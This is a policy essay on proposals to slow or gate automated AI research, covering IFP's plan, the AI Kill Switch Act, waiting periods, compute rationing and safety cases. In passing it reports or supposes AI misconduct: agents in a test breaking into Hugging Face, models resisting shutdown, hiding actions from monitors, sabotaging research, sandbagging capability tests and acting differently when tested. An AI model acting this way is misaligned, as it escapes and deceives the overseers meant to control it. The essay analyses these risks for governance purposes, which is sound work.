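IFP reaches a similar position from the July letter. It does not think automated AI research justifies intervention today, and it proposes five criteria for policies that governments could adopt in the meantime. A policy should:

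- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

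Under IFP's version of pacing, experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. Nothing would change unless research crossed a threshold, in which case companies would get incentives to move staff and compute into new products, safety research or defences against misuse. Some AI companies' safety policies have the same if-then form.

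People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on this approach. Someone who thinks AI will never automate research gives up nothing by accepting a rule that applies only if it does. But IFP has not set the thresholds or designed the incentives, the parts people are most likely to dispute.

Its 23 recommendations have seven purposes:

| Purpose | Recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
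| Find out what AI companies are doing | 1–2 | Voluntary publication of data on automated research; laws on risk management, incident reports and whistleblowers |
| Build government expertise | 3–5 | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; better intelligence on Chinese AI |
| Plan a response | 6 | Guidelines with risk thresholds, required levels of human oversight, and plans for moving researchers and compute |
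| Develop ways to verify agreements | 7–12 | A public-private consortium, prize competitions and a pilot data centre |
| Make society more resilient | 13–14 | Free AI tools for finding and fixing flaws in open-source code; $80 million a year for early detection of new pathogens |
| Extend the American lead | 15–21 | Tighter export controls on chips; protection of model weights; more electricity and data centres |
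| Prepare for international cooperation | 22–23 | Risk guidelines developed with China and among countries with national AI institutes |

The largest group of IFP's 23 recommendations would extend the American lead over China, and some of these, such as building more data centres, would probably speed up AI development. IFP argues that a country with a longer lead can be more cautious. It estimates that the current lead is about eight months and thinks policy could, in the best case, extend it to more than two years. But the extra time would help only if American companies used it to be careful, and none of the recommendations would require them to.

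Most of the plan would give the government information or expertise, and none of it would create a new government power to stop an American company from training a model.

### What AI companies have to disclose

Governments can get information from companies in two ways. Transparency rules make a company publish information, which lets outside researchers check it. Reporting rules make a company give information to an agency in confidence, which suits trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

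California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly transparency laws. They require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock note that companies were already publishing similar documents voluntarily, so the laws mostly make an existing practice mandatory. The frameworks must cover models that a company uses only internally, but IFP says they need not include anything specific to automated research. IFP also says that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

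Under the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, a company also writes a report on how each model complies with the company's framework, and in some cases sends these documents to the European AI Office.

In the United States, the Frontier Act would fill some of the gaps. As introduced in July, it would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. IFP supports these duties but would keep the reporting of other information voluntary, including how much compute goes to AI-designed experiments and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. That is an odd choice for a plan built on thresholds, because a regulator would need those numbers to know whether a company had crossed one. IFP does want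 government staff to work inside the companies, where they might see some of this data.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. An engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal activity. That leaves a large gap, because AI development can be dangerous without being illegal. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone or breaking any law.

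The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would protect employees who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if no one had broken a law. It went to a House committee in May 2025. By late November 2026 the committee had not held a markup, a session to amend and vote on the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

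### Who would understand the information

A 72-hour report is useful only if the agency can tell whether it describes a bug or an emergency. In the United States, that job would mostly fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and $84 million a year, or about $457,000 per person including computing and other costs. IFP considers this a minimum and thinks managing an actual response to automated research would take substantially more.

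IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, and the authority to pay AI companies for safety work, for example by subsidising their safety researchers' compute. IFP also proposes a highly secure government data centre, where officials could test dangerous models with less risk of the models escaping. The research organisation RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale version $277–345 million.

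Hiring may be harder than funding, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. This would be quick and fairly cheap, but many reservists would work, or hope to work, for the companies involved in the emergency. A permanent staff would have fewer conflicts of interest and more practice with the government's systems.

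### The AI Kill Switch Act

Even with information and expertise, a government needs legal authority to stop AI development. Two bills in the House of Representatives would grant it. WLRN reports that the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the secretary of homeland security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. According to the draft text on Lieu's website, it would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

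Such a company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. These incidents include a system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage.

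After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary could determine that a covered incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so the order would not destroy the model. If the company defied the order, it could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the fine for a while, but the attorney general could also take it to court.

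### Whether anyone would use the option

If AI never becomes dangerous enough to justify a slowdown, some of this preparation will have been unnecessary, but the loss would be small. IFP's proposed yearly budget for CAISI is less than the computing cost at which the AI Kill Switch Act would begin to cover a single system. Many of the other measures, such as fixing flaws in widely used software and detecting new diseases early, would be worthwhile anyway.

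It would be worse if the danger arrived and the government still did nothing. IFP says nobody has to follow its guidelines exactly, and that crossing a risk threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax could consider moving them and decide not to. Politicians might also cite the preparations as a reason not to do anything more demanding.

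Winter and Bullock reply that preparation is at least politically realistic, so people who want stricter measures should support it too. The failure of a bill in Utah suggests that even this claim is optimistic. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill, by a Republican legislator, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House wrote in February that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state senate after passing a House committee without dissent.

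The November elections improved the prospects for legislation in Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

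Congress could make the option to slow down harder to ignore by writing into law a binding trigger that would automatically put a restriction into effect. Winter and Bullock are open to rules of this kind. But legislators would have to choose the trigger now, while they know little about where the danger begins, and a large part of the case for waiting is that it avoids such guesses. Preparation alone can make a later decision easier and better informed, but it can't make an unwilling government slow AI down.

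### A trigger that comes too late

Winter and Bullock want governments to act when the need becomes clear, but if AI is improving exponentially, there may be little time between the first clear evidence of a danger and the danger itself. In IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps in capability like the one seen with Claude Mythos happen every week or even every day. IFP asks how long policymakers would then have to choose a response, but does not answer.

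This problem is acute in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The draft text is narrower, because the secretary can give an order only after an incident, and incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count.

The bill therefore probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, even though its sponsors cited it as a reason for the bill. The agents were taking part in a test, and OpenAI had not released the model, according to Broadband Breakfast. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could perhaps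 use those updates to include unreleased models. But only Congress could change the exemption for testing, which is in a different definition.

Timing would also have been a problem. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, eight days after it ended. A company that took the full 15 days to report such an attack would be reporting it long after it was over. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government would be "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

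Better drafting would help governments act earlier. The Frontier Act's test of "imminent" risk would let the government act before the damage, and IFP's thresholds would depend on what AI research can do, so nobody would have to wait for an accident. But an early trigger needs good measurements, and these are hard to get. METR, for example, was uncertain whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold. If the evidence is usually that ambiguous, a government that waits for clarity will probably wait too long, so governments would need to decide in advance how much uncertainty they are willing to accept when they act.

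### Abuse of emergency powers

Thierer thinks a shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a rogue AI. He also expects companies to do only what the government requires for safety, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. But that second worry applies to most safety standards, and companies required to be able to turn a system off would still be free to do more.

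Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of abuse. They think the government's dispute with Anthropic shows both this danger and why a government might need such powers. Officials appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need to quickly cut a company out of military supply chains or force it to change a model.

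They respond by concentrating on measures that are hard to use against anyone, such as testing models and hiring experts, and by relying on elected officials to supervise the agencies. This works for most of the measures they list, but in the United States they count the White House among the supervisors, which offers little protection when the White House is behind the abuse. Their response also leaves open what the government should do if it needs to stop something.

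Supporters of a specific shutdown law can reply that governments improvise when they have no suitable power. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports a statement by the AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities. A law that specifies when officials may intervene, and requires them to explain themselves to Congress, is better than using export controls for this purpose. But it would reduce abuse only if officials used it instead of the older powers, and the Act would leave those powers unchanged.

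The bill gives companies little quick protection against an unjustified order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer, with no answer counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, so a company shut down without good reason could lose many of its customers before a judge looked at the order. Congress could fix this by making every order expire after a week or two unless a court confirmed it, which would not slow the government's first response.

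## The case for speed limits on AI research

A government that only prepares for a slowdown puts off the decision to slow down and may never make it. Supporters of speed limits want a rule in force before anyone has proved that a particular model is dangerous. Like a speed limit on a road, the rule would apply to careful companies as well as careless ones.

One reason to regulate speed is that people disagree about what else to regulate. Some fear that AI will seize control, others that it will gradually push people aside or concentrate power in a few hands. They also disagree about what protection would be enough. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof suggests that a general slowdown could be preferable to a fight over what counts as safe enough. Though unsure whether slowing down is or will ever be desirable, felipecalerof wants good tools to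 exist in case it is.

People who dislike AI regulation might also prefer a speed limit to the alternatives. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) predicts that if AI progress frightens politicians who have no better plan, they will do something blunt, such as shutting down a company or banning new models. A moderate limit could prevent that by giving defenders and legislators time to react. The prediction is speculative, but the government has already improvised by using export controls against two Anthropic models.

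Most of the proposals either make a company wait before it uses a new model for research or limit how much compute it can use for research.

### Making a new model wait

Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could contribute to research aimed at improving future models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep the loop of AI building AI from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helped to make the next one.

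Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Work on security, alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) and other safety problems is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei says the period may grow, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times. But he describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments and has not promised to make them permanent, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

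The embedded evaluators that Amodei also wants the law to require could check compliance by looking at which models a company's researchers were using. They would have to watch for at least three ways around the rule. First, if the wait applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could make several small improvements, each too small to count. Second, it could label capability research as safety research. Third, it could argue about when training ended. Developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run, so if the 90 days began at the end of that run, a company could use them to finish the model, with very little delay to its work. Legislators would need to start the 90 days at the last substantial change to the model and define "substantial".

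A week after the employees' open letter, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a stricter version in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under one option, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This model-age rule works like Amodei's wait, but the delay is three to four and a half times as long. It also covers every new model, so a company could not avoid it by improving in small steps. Auditors would still have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do with practice. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies exploited them.

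A model that is secretly hostile to its developers could do the most damage as a researcher, because it could sabotage experiments or train its successor to share its goals. The age rule would keep the newest models out of AI research for nine months. It would also probably give the public new models before the company's own researchers could use them, whereas staff now work with models that outsiders have not seen.

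Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests two variants as stopgaps: a six-month lag, and a fixed cut-off that would forbid using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. Because the cut-off would not move forward with the frontier as a lag does, it would burden companies more each month. It would also be easier to check, because an auditor would only need a list of permitted models.

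### Rationing compute

The simplest rule in the AI Futures Project's post is a temporary pause. A company would have to use all of its compute for external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. Any chips customers did not need would sit idle. The company could keep earning money but could not train a frontier model. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap until the government has something better.

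A company could prepare for the pause by generating a large stock of training data. During the pause, its engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply, and those savings would still be useful when training resumed. The pause would therefore limit the capability of the best model more reliably than the knowledge needed to build a better one.

A longer-lasting version would require each company to devote minimum shares of its compute to certain uses, for example at least 70% to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that it publishes or to safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training new models and running experiments. The AI Futures Project would introduce either these minimums or the model-age rule, not both, but it would allow companies to combine the age rule with a minimum for published safety work.

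Auditors with extensive access to a company would check where its compute went. Counting chips is easier than judging research, but serving customers can be a form of research. A company could sell access to a friendly firm, which would use the model to produce training data and then sell the data back. It could also train new models on records of its customers' conversations. The proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on any data saved while serving customers. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be sufficient to enforce the shares if the penalties were harsh enough, though it would prefer auditors.

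Leicht thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they look fairly easy to game. The AI Futures Project's partial answer is to measure the output as well. The government would test companies' internal models, ideally with some private tests, and raise the minimums if capabilities were still growing too quickly. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on the relevant tasks and seeing whether it suddenly did much better.

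Minimum shares also let research compute grow with a company's total compute. Under a 5% rule, a company that doubled its stock of chips could double its research compute without breaking the rule. Westover's proposal avoids this by capping research compute at zero, or at 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026. felipecalerof would also use a fixed cap, with a progressive tax on research compute below it, so that each extra unit costs more than the last.

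felipecalerof argues that caps suit dangers that could arrive suddenly, while taxes suit harms that grow gradually, such as social disruption. A tax lets companies continue the research they value most and drop the rest. But as AI becomes more profitable, companies will be willing to pay more, so a fixed-rate tax will slow them less and less. felipecalerof would add a separate cap on the size of any single training run. This could only be a backstop, because the final training run uses only about a tenth of a company's research compute, and most of the rest goes on finding out what to train.

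### Where each rule adds time

The AI Futures Project tested its proposals in its own forecasting model, once with the median assumptions of each of two of its researchers. In the compute case, the 70% and 25% minimums take effect when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which they would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. The minimums leave 5% of a company's compute for capability research, but the project assumes that the published safety research will accidentally help capabilities as much as another 5% would. Capability research therefore gets the equivalent of 10% of the company's compute.

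Both rules slow progress in the model, but the compute minimums add most of their delay while AI is still relatively weak. The nine-month rule allows faster progress than the minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. The AI Futures Project considers extra time at the later stage more valuable, because the danger is greater then and the available AI can do more of the safety research.

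This result comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, but simple arithmetic shows why it is plausible. Suppose a company builds four generations of AI, and each one doubles the speed of research. The four development cycles take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, for a total of 11.25 months. The table compares four rules. In the first, a compute limit doubles the length of every cycle. In the second, all research stops for three months before each cycle. In the other two, researchers must wait to use the newest model but can keep using the ones they already have.

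| Length in months | No rule | Compute limit that halves research speed | Three-month wait, all research stops | Three-month wait, older models keep working | Nine-month age rule, older models keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 6 | 12 | 9 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Second cycle | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Third cycle | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Fourth cycle | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
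| Total | 11.25 | 22.5 | 23.25 | 16.5 | 24 |

The compute limit and the full three-month stop give similar totals, 22.5 and 23.25 months. The compute limit adds six months to the first cycle but only about three weeks to the last. The stop adds three months to every cycle, which makes the last one five times as long and prevents any cycle from being shorter than three months.

That floor matters if the cycles keep shrinking. Without a rule, cycles of 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on never add up to more than 12 months, however many generations the company builds. A compute limit that doubles the length of every cycle raises that ceiling to 24 months, so the runaway arrives a year later. With a three-month stop before each cycle, 20 generations take at least five years. People who worry about recursive self-improvement have this kind of acceleration in mind, although the need for chips, data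 and experiments would keep a real company from building an unlimited number of models in a year. A full stop between generations is much better at preventing this acceleration than a constant reduction in research speed.

Amodei's proposal is closer to the three-month wait in which older models keep working than to the full stop, because only the new model has to wait. In the second cycle, the older model gets half the work done during the three-month wait. By the third, it finishes the whole cycle before the newest model is allowed to start. The fourth cycle takes only a month and a half, so the wait no longer keeps cycles to a minimum of three months. The wait adds 5.25 months in total, less than half of what the full stop would add. A two-month wait would add 3.75 months, and Anthropic's 14-day version about four weeks. The nine-month rule still adds more than a year, because the older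 models it permits are much further behind.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that each model makes research twice as fast. If new models were no better at research than old ones, researchers could use the old ones during the wait and lose nothing. A compute limit would slow the company down in either case. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that people who doubt that AI will speed up AI research very much have less reason to oppose an age rule, because if they are right, it will slow research very little. This is one of the best arguments for an age rule, although a company would still have to pay for auditors and paperwork.

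The same arithmetic supports a complaint about Amodei's proposal from Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI. According to Common Dreams, Yoon called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from dramatically accelerating. In the example, development cycles fall from 7.5 months to 1.5 even with a 90-day wait. The rule also does not limit the size of each improvement. Even if all research stopped for 90 days before each generation, a company could in principle build four generations in a year. If each doubled METR's time horizon, the doubling time would be three months, faster than today's. A 90-day wait might prevent the most extreme acceleration, but it cannot be relied on to hold progress at its current rate.

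### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Both kinds of rule favour safety research, so companies will be tempted to give that label to as much of their work as possible. The label would often be partly accurate. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of this kind. A company's researchers also know far more than a regulator about which effect they are trying to achieve.

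Its solution is to require companies to publish the work, so that auditors do not have to classify it. If a company used its 25% share to improve capabilities, it would pay for all the research and then share the results with its competitors. That would remove most of the incentive to cheat, and outsiders could spot the worst abuses by reading what the company published.

Too much openness would make the research less useful, however. A company that had to publish its code would not want to run safety experiments on its most advanced system, so it might study an older, less relevant one. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5% share, low enough that it would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish the results and code by default, with exceptions agreed in advance for details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask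 auditors for further exceptions, but any progress in capabilities would have to be published. The government would adjust these rules until they produced safety research without too much progress in capabilities, and only then raise the share to about 25%.

This is a sensible way to test an idea that may not work, but under a purely American rule, Chinese companies can also read whatever American companies publish for each other. The AI Futures Project accepts this for safety research, though it is less keen on making American companies publish all their AI research unless other countries agree to require the same.

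Anthropic's 14-day wait lacks this safeguard, because the company can use a new model for safety work during the wait without publishing the results. That matters little in a two-week experiment, but it would matter more under a law that imposed a 90-day wait on companies that did not want to comply. Such a law could combine the longer wait with the publication rule, so that a company could use its newest model for safety research during the wait only if it published the research.

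### Progress that the limits would miss

AI companies made progress for years before models could do much research, and people would still have ideas under any of these rules. An age rule would let human researchers and older models use all the company's compute. They could still think through ideas under a compute rule, and during a full pause they could plan experiments to run on the day it ended.

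A compute limit would also slow human-led research, because ideas about AI need testing and tests need chips. A company with 5% of its former compute could test far fewer ideas. An age rule would do less to slow human-led research, but its purpose is to slow the feedback from each model to the next, and ordinary human progress is not what its supporters fear most. If human-led progress alone proved too fast, the government would need a compute limit as well, although the AI Futures Project prefers choosing one of the two.

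A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post argued that under the nine-month rule, capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. A company could build two successively better models before using either for research. Customers could use both models in the meantime and would notice many kinds of bad behaviour, but they would probably not learn how a model behaves when it has access to the company's experiments and can influence its successor. Giving new models limited research tasks under close supervision would help, but auditors would then have another exception to police.

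The government must also decide when to begin. felipecalerof argues that a six-month pause well before AI becomes dangerous delays everything by up to six months without adding time at the stage when safety research would be most useful. The pause may even shorten that stage, because chips and algorithms keep improving during it and make progress faster afterwards. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's decision to postpone the main training of its next model from November to January. The delay gives its staff more time to improve security, but on its own it will not make the company's later models arrive further apart.

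One reply is to keep the limit in place through the dangerous period, as felipecalerof recommends, with a cap that rises slowly. Starting early then has greater drawbacks, but it lets officials learn how to run the system and avoids relying on a future government to act at the right moment. The AI Futures Project is divided about whether to slow down aggressively today, as some members think this would clearly do good and others think it would make little difference or be only slightly beneficial. They all favour starting with a moderate version, such as a 5–20% minimum for published safety research.

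### Research that moves elsewhere

A company could try to escape an American limit by moving its research to a data centre abroad or hiring a foreign contractor. Congress could reduce such evasion by writing the rule to cover everything a company and its contractors do, wherever their chips are. It could not apply the rule to a foreign competitor with no American business.

How much that matters depends on how far ahead American companies are. The AI Futures Project puts their lead over China at about four to eight months, but thinks Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped. Much of Chinese companies' progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using ideas that Americans discovered, so a slowdown would leave them with less to copy. On this estimate, a purely American limit can slow progress by a year or so at most before Chinese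 companies catch up. A 90-day wait for one generation would fit comfortably within that, but waits over many generations add up and might not. In the worked example, the nine-month rule delays four generations by nearly 13 months in total.

The wait may also affect competition among American companies. They are rarely more than a few months apart, so Freedom Bunker objects that 60 to 90 days would be a large share of any company's lead. If every leading company has to wait after each new model, the wait need not change their order. But a follower whose model matches the leader's without exceeding it might not have to wait, depending on how the law defines a "significantly" more capable model. It could then catch up while the leader waits, which would give companies a reason not to be first.

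### Passing a limit in time

The AI Futures Project says the US government could require companies to slow down today with essentially no further preparation. A reader commenting on the post disagrees, arguing that no existing law mentions limits on research compute or on the use of new models. The closest is the Defense Production Act, but it exists to increase factory production, so using it to restrict data centres would invite a court challenge. The reader estimates that passing a new statute, setting up an agency and completing the usual one to two years of rule-making would take four to six years in total. Another commenter replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

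A rule that took four to six years would come far too late to stop AI research from accelerating in 2027 or 2028. But the estimate fits some of these proposals better than others. Congress could write a waiting period or a list of permitted models into a statute, as it does with many deadlines, and leave only the definitions to an agency. Minimum compute shares that depend on regular capability tests would need more staff and more rules. This favours the simpler limits if the aim is to have a rule in place soon.

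It would help if the companies wanted such a law. Amodei has said he intends to make legislation on his principles one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the proposals, doubts it. According to Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill Anthropic had lobbied for was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state AI laws and allowed the government to block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

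## The case for making each step depend on evidence of safety

A speed limit delays safe and dangerous models equally. Supporters of evidence gates want the delay to depend on how well the developer can show that the next step is safe. A company with good evidence might hardly slow down, while one with none would have to stop until it had some.

An evidence gate gives companies a reason to become safer, which a waiting period does not. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The AI Futures Project says slowing down would probably help, but the company should withdraw the model until it has a remedy, which an evidence gate would require. The company might also choose a design that was ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, because that design would get through the gate sooner.

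### From company promises to law

AI companies wrote the first policies of this kind themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents within nine months. These policies have an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must block such help with filters and secure the model against theft before going any further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

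A voluntary gate is weak because the company sets the condition, runs the test, judges the result and can change the rules afterwards. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

For several years Anthropic asked legislators only for transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too unclear for a detailed law. By June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had shown what a model could do to computer security, he thought they were clear enough for binding rules, which he based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft.

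### What a safety case contains

The usual form of evidence would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long relied on safety cases. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required North Sea operators to submit a safety case for each platform and get the regulator to accept it. The operator has to make the argument because it knows the platform best, and the regulator's job is to look for flaws in it.

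Suppose an AI company wants a new model to write code for its next training run. Its safety case would need:

- a precise claim, stating which model will do what work with what access, and how likely it is to cause what harm over what period;
- a list of the ways it could cause that harm, such as hiding a flaw in the code or copying its own weights to an outside computer;
- an argument about each of them;
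- evidence for each argument, including tests by people who tried to make the safeguards fail;
- the conditions under which the case lapses, and the name of the person who must then withdraw the model.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a company could make that its AI is safe. The company can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. A fourth argument, for the future, is that people can defer to AI advisers that have earned their trust. Inability is the easiest to test, but companies can no longer argue it as their models improve. They then have to rely on controls or trust, and the evidence for both is weaker if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

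A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for thirty years must be safe. An AI company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has at least as strong a motive to conclude that the model is safe, so who reviews the case matters as much as what it contains.

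### Who decides, and at which step

In June, Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Testers would check for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model's deployment if the risk was unacceptable. The power to block deployment would not have allowed it to stop the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month later.

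His November outline covers more of the development process. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would also have to assess the risks when they begin training a frontier model and when they begin using it internally. A government agency or testers it had approved would check the model, and the authorities could block training and internal use as well as release. A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits.

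Anthropic's lobbying has been more modest. In October, Politico obtained the company's confidential draft bill. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A regulator would struggle to apply that test before training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

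Zvi Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that they would restrain a company that treated them as a formality. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California law and another that it actually uses. The leading companies already test their models before release, so a law that only required tests would change little. Its effect would depend on who judges the results and what happens to a company that fails. Evaluators embedded in the companies could help judge the results, though he thinks the companies have not given them as much access as employees have.

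OpenAI justifies its proposal differently. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. A safety case showing that a model behaves well would not address that risk. They therefore want to cap capability at thresholds that rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve.

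The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI finds harder as they become more capable. Developers currently rely heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's chief scientist gave a successor to this method as an example of a milestone that companies might have to reach before continuing. But he did not settle on a milestone or say who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The company's statement a week later also left enforcement and the role of governments open.

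An industry standards body, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favours, could do some of that work. A comparable body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them, under the supervision of a government agency. Expulsion is a severe penalty because the law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to belong. If membership of an AI standards body were voluntary, a company that disliked a decision could leave.

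The Frontier Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk. A company without good evidence of safety could therefore continue until someone found good evidence of danger, whereas an evidence gate would require the company to provide evidence of safety first.

State laws mostly enforce the companies' own promises. Under California's SB 53, a developer does not need state approval for its safety framework or the report it publishes on each new frontier model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026 with Anthropic's support, adds outside audits. An auditor can discover that a company broke its promises, but a company that promised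 very little can easily pass.

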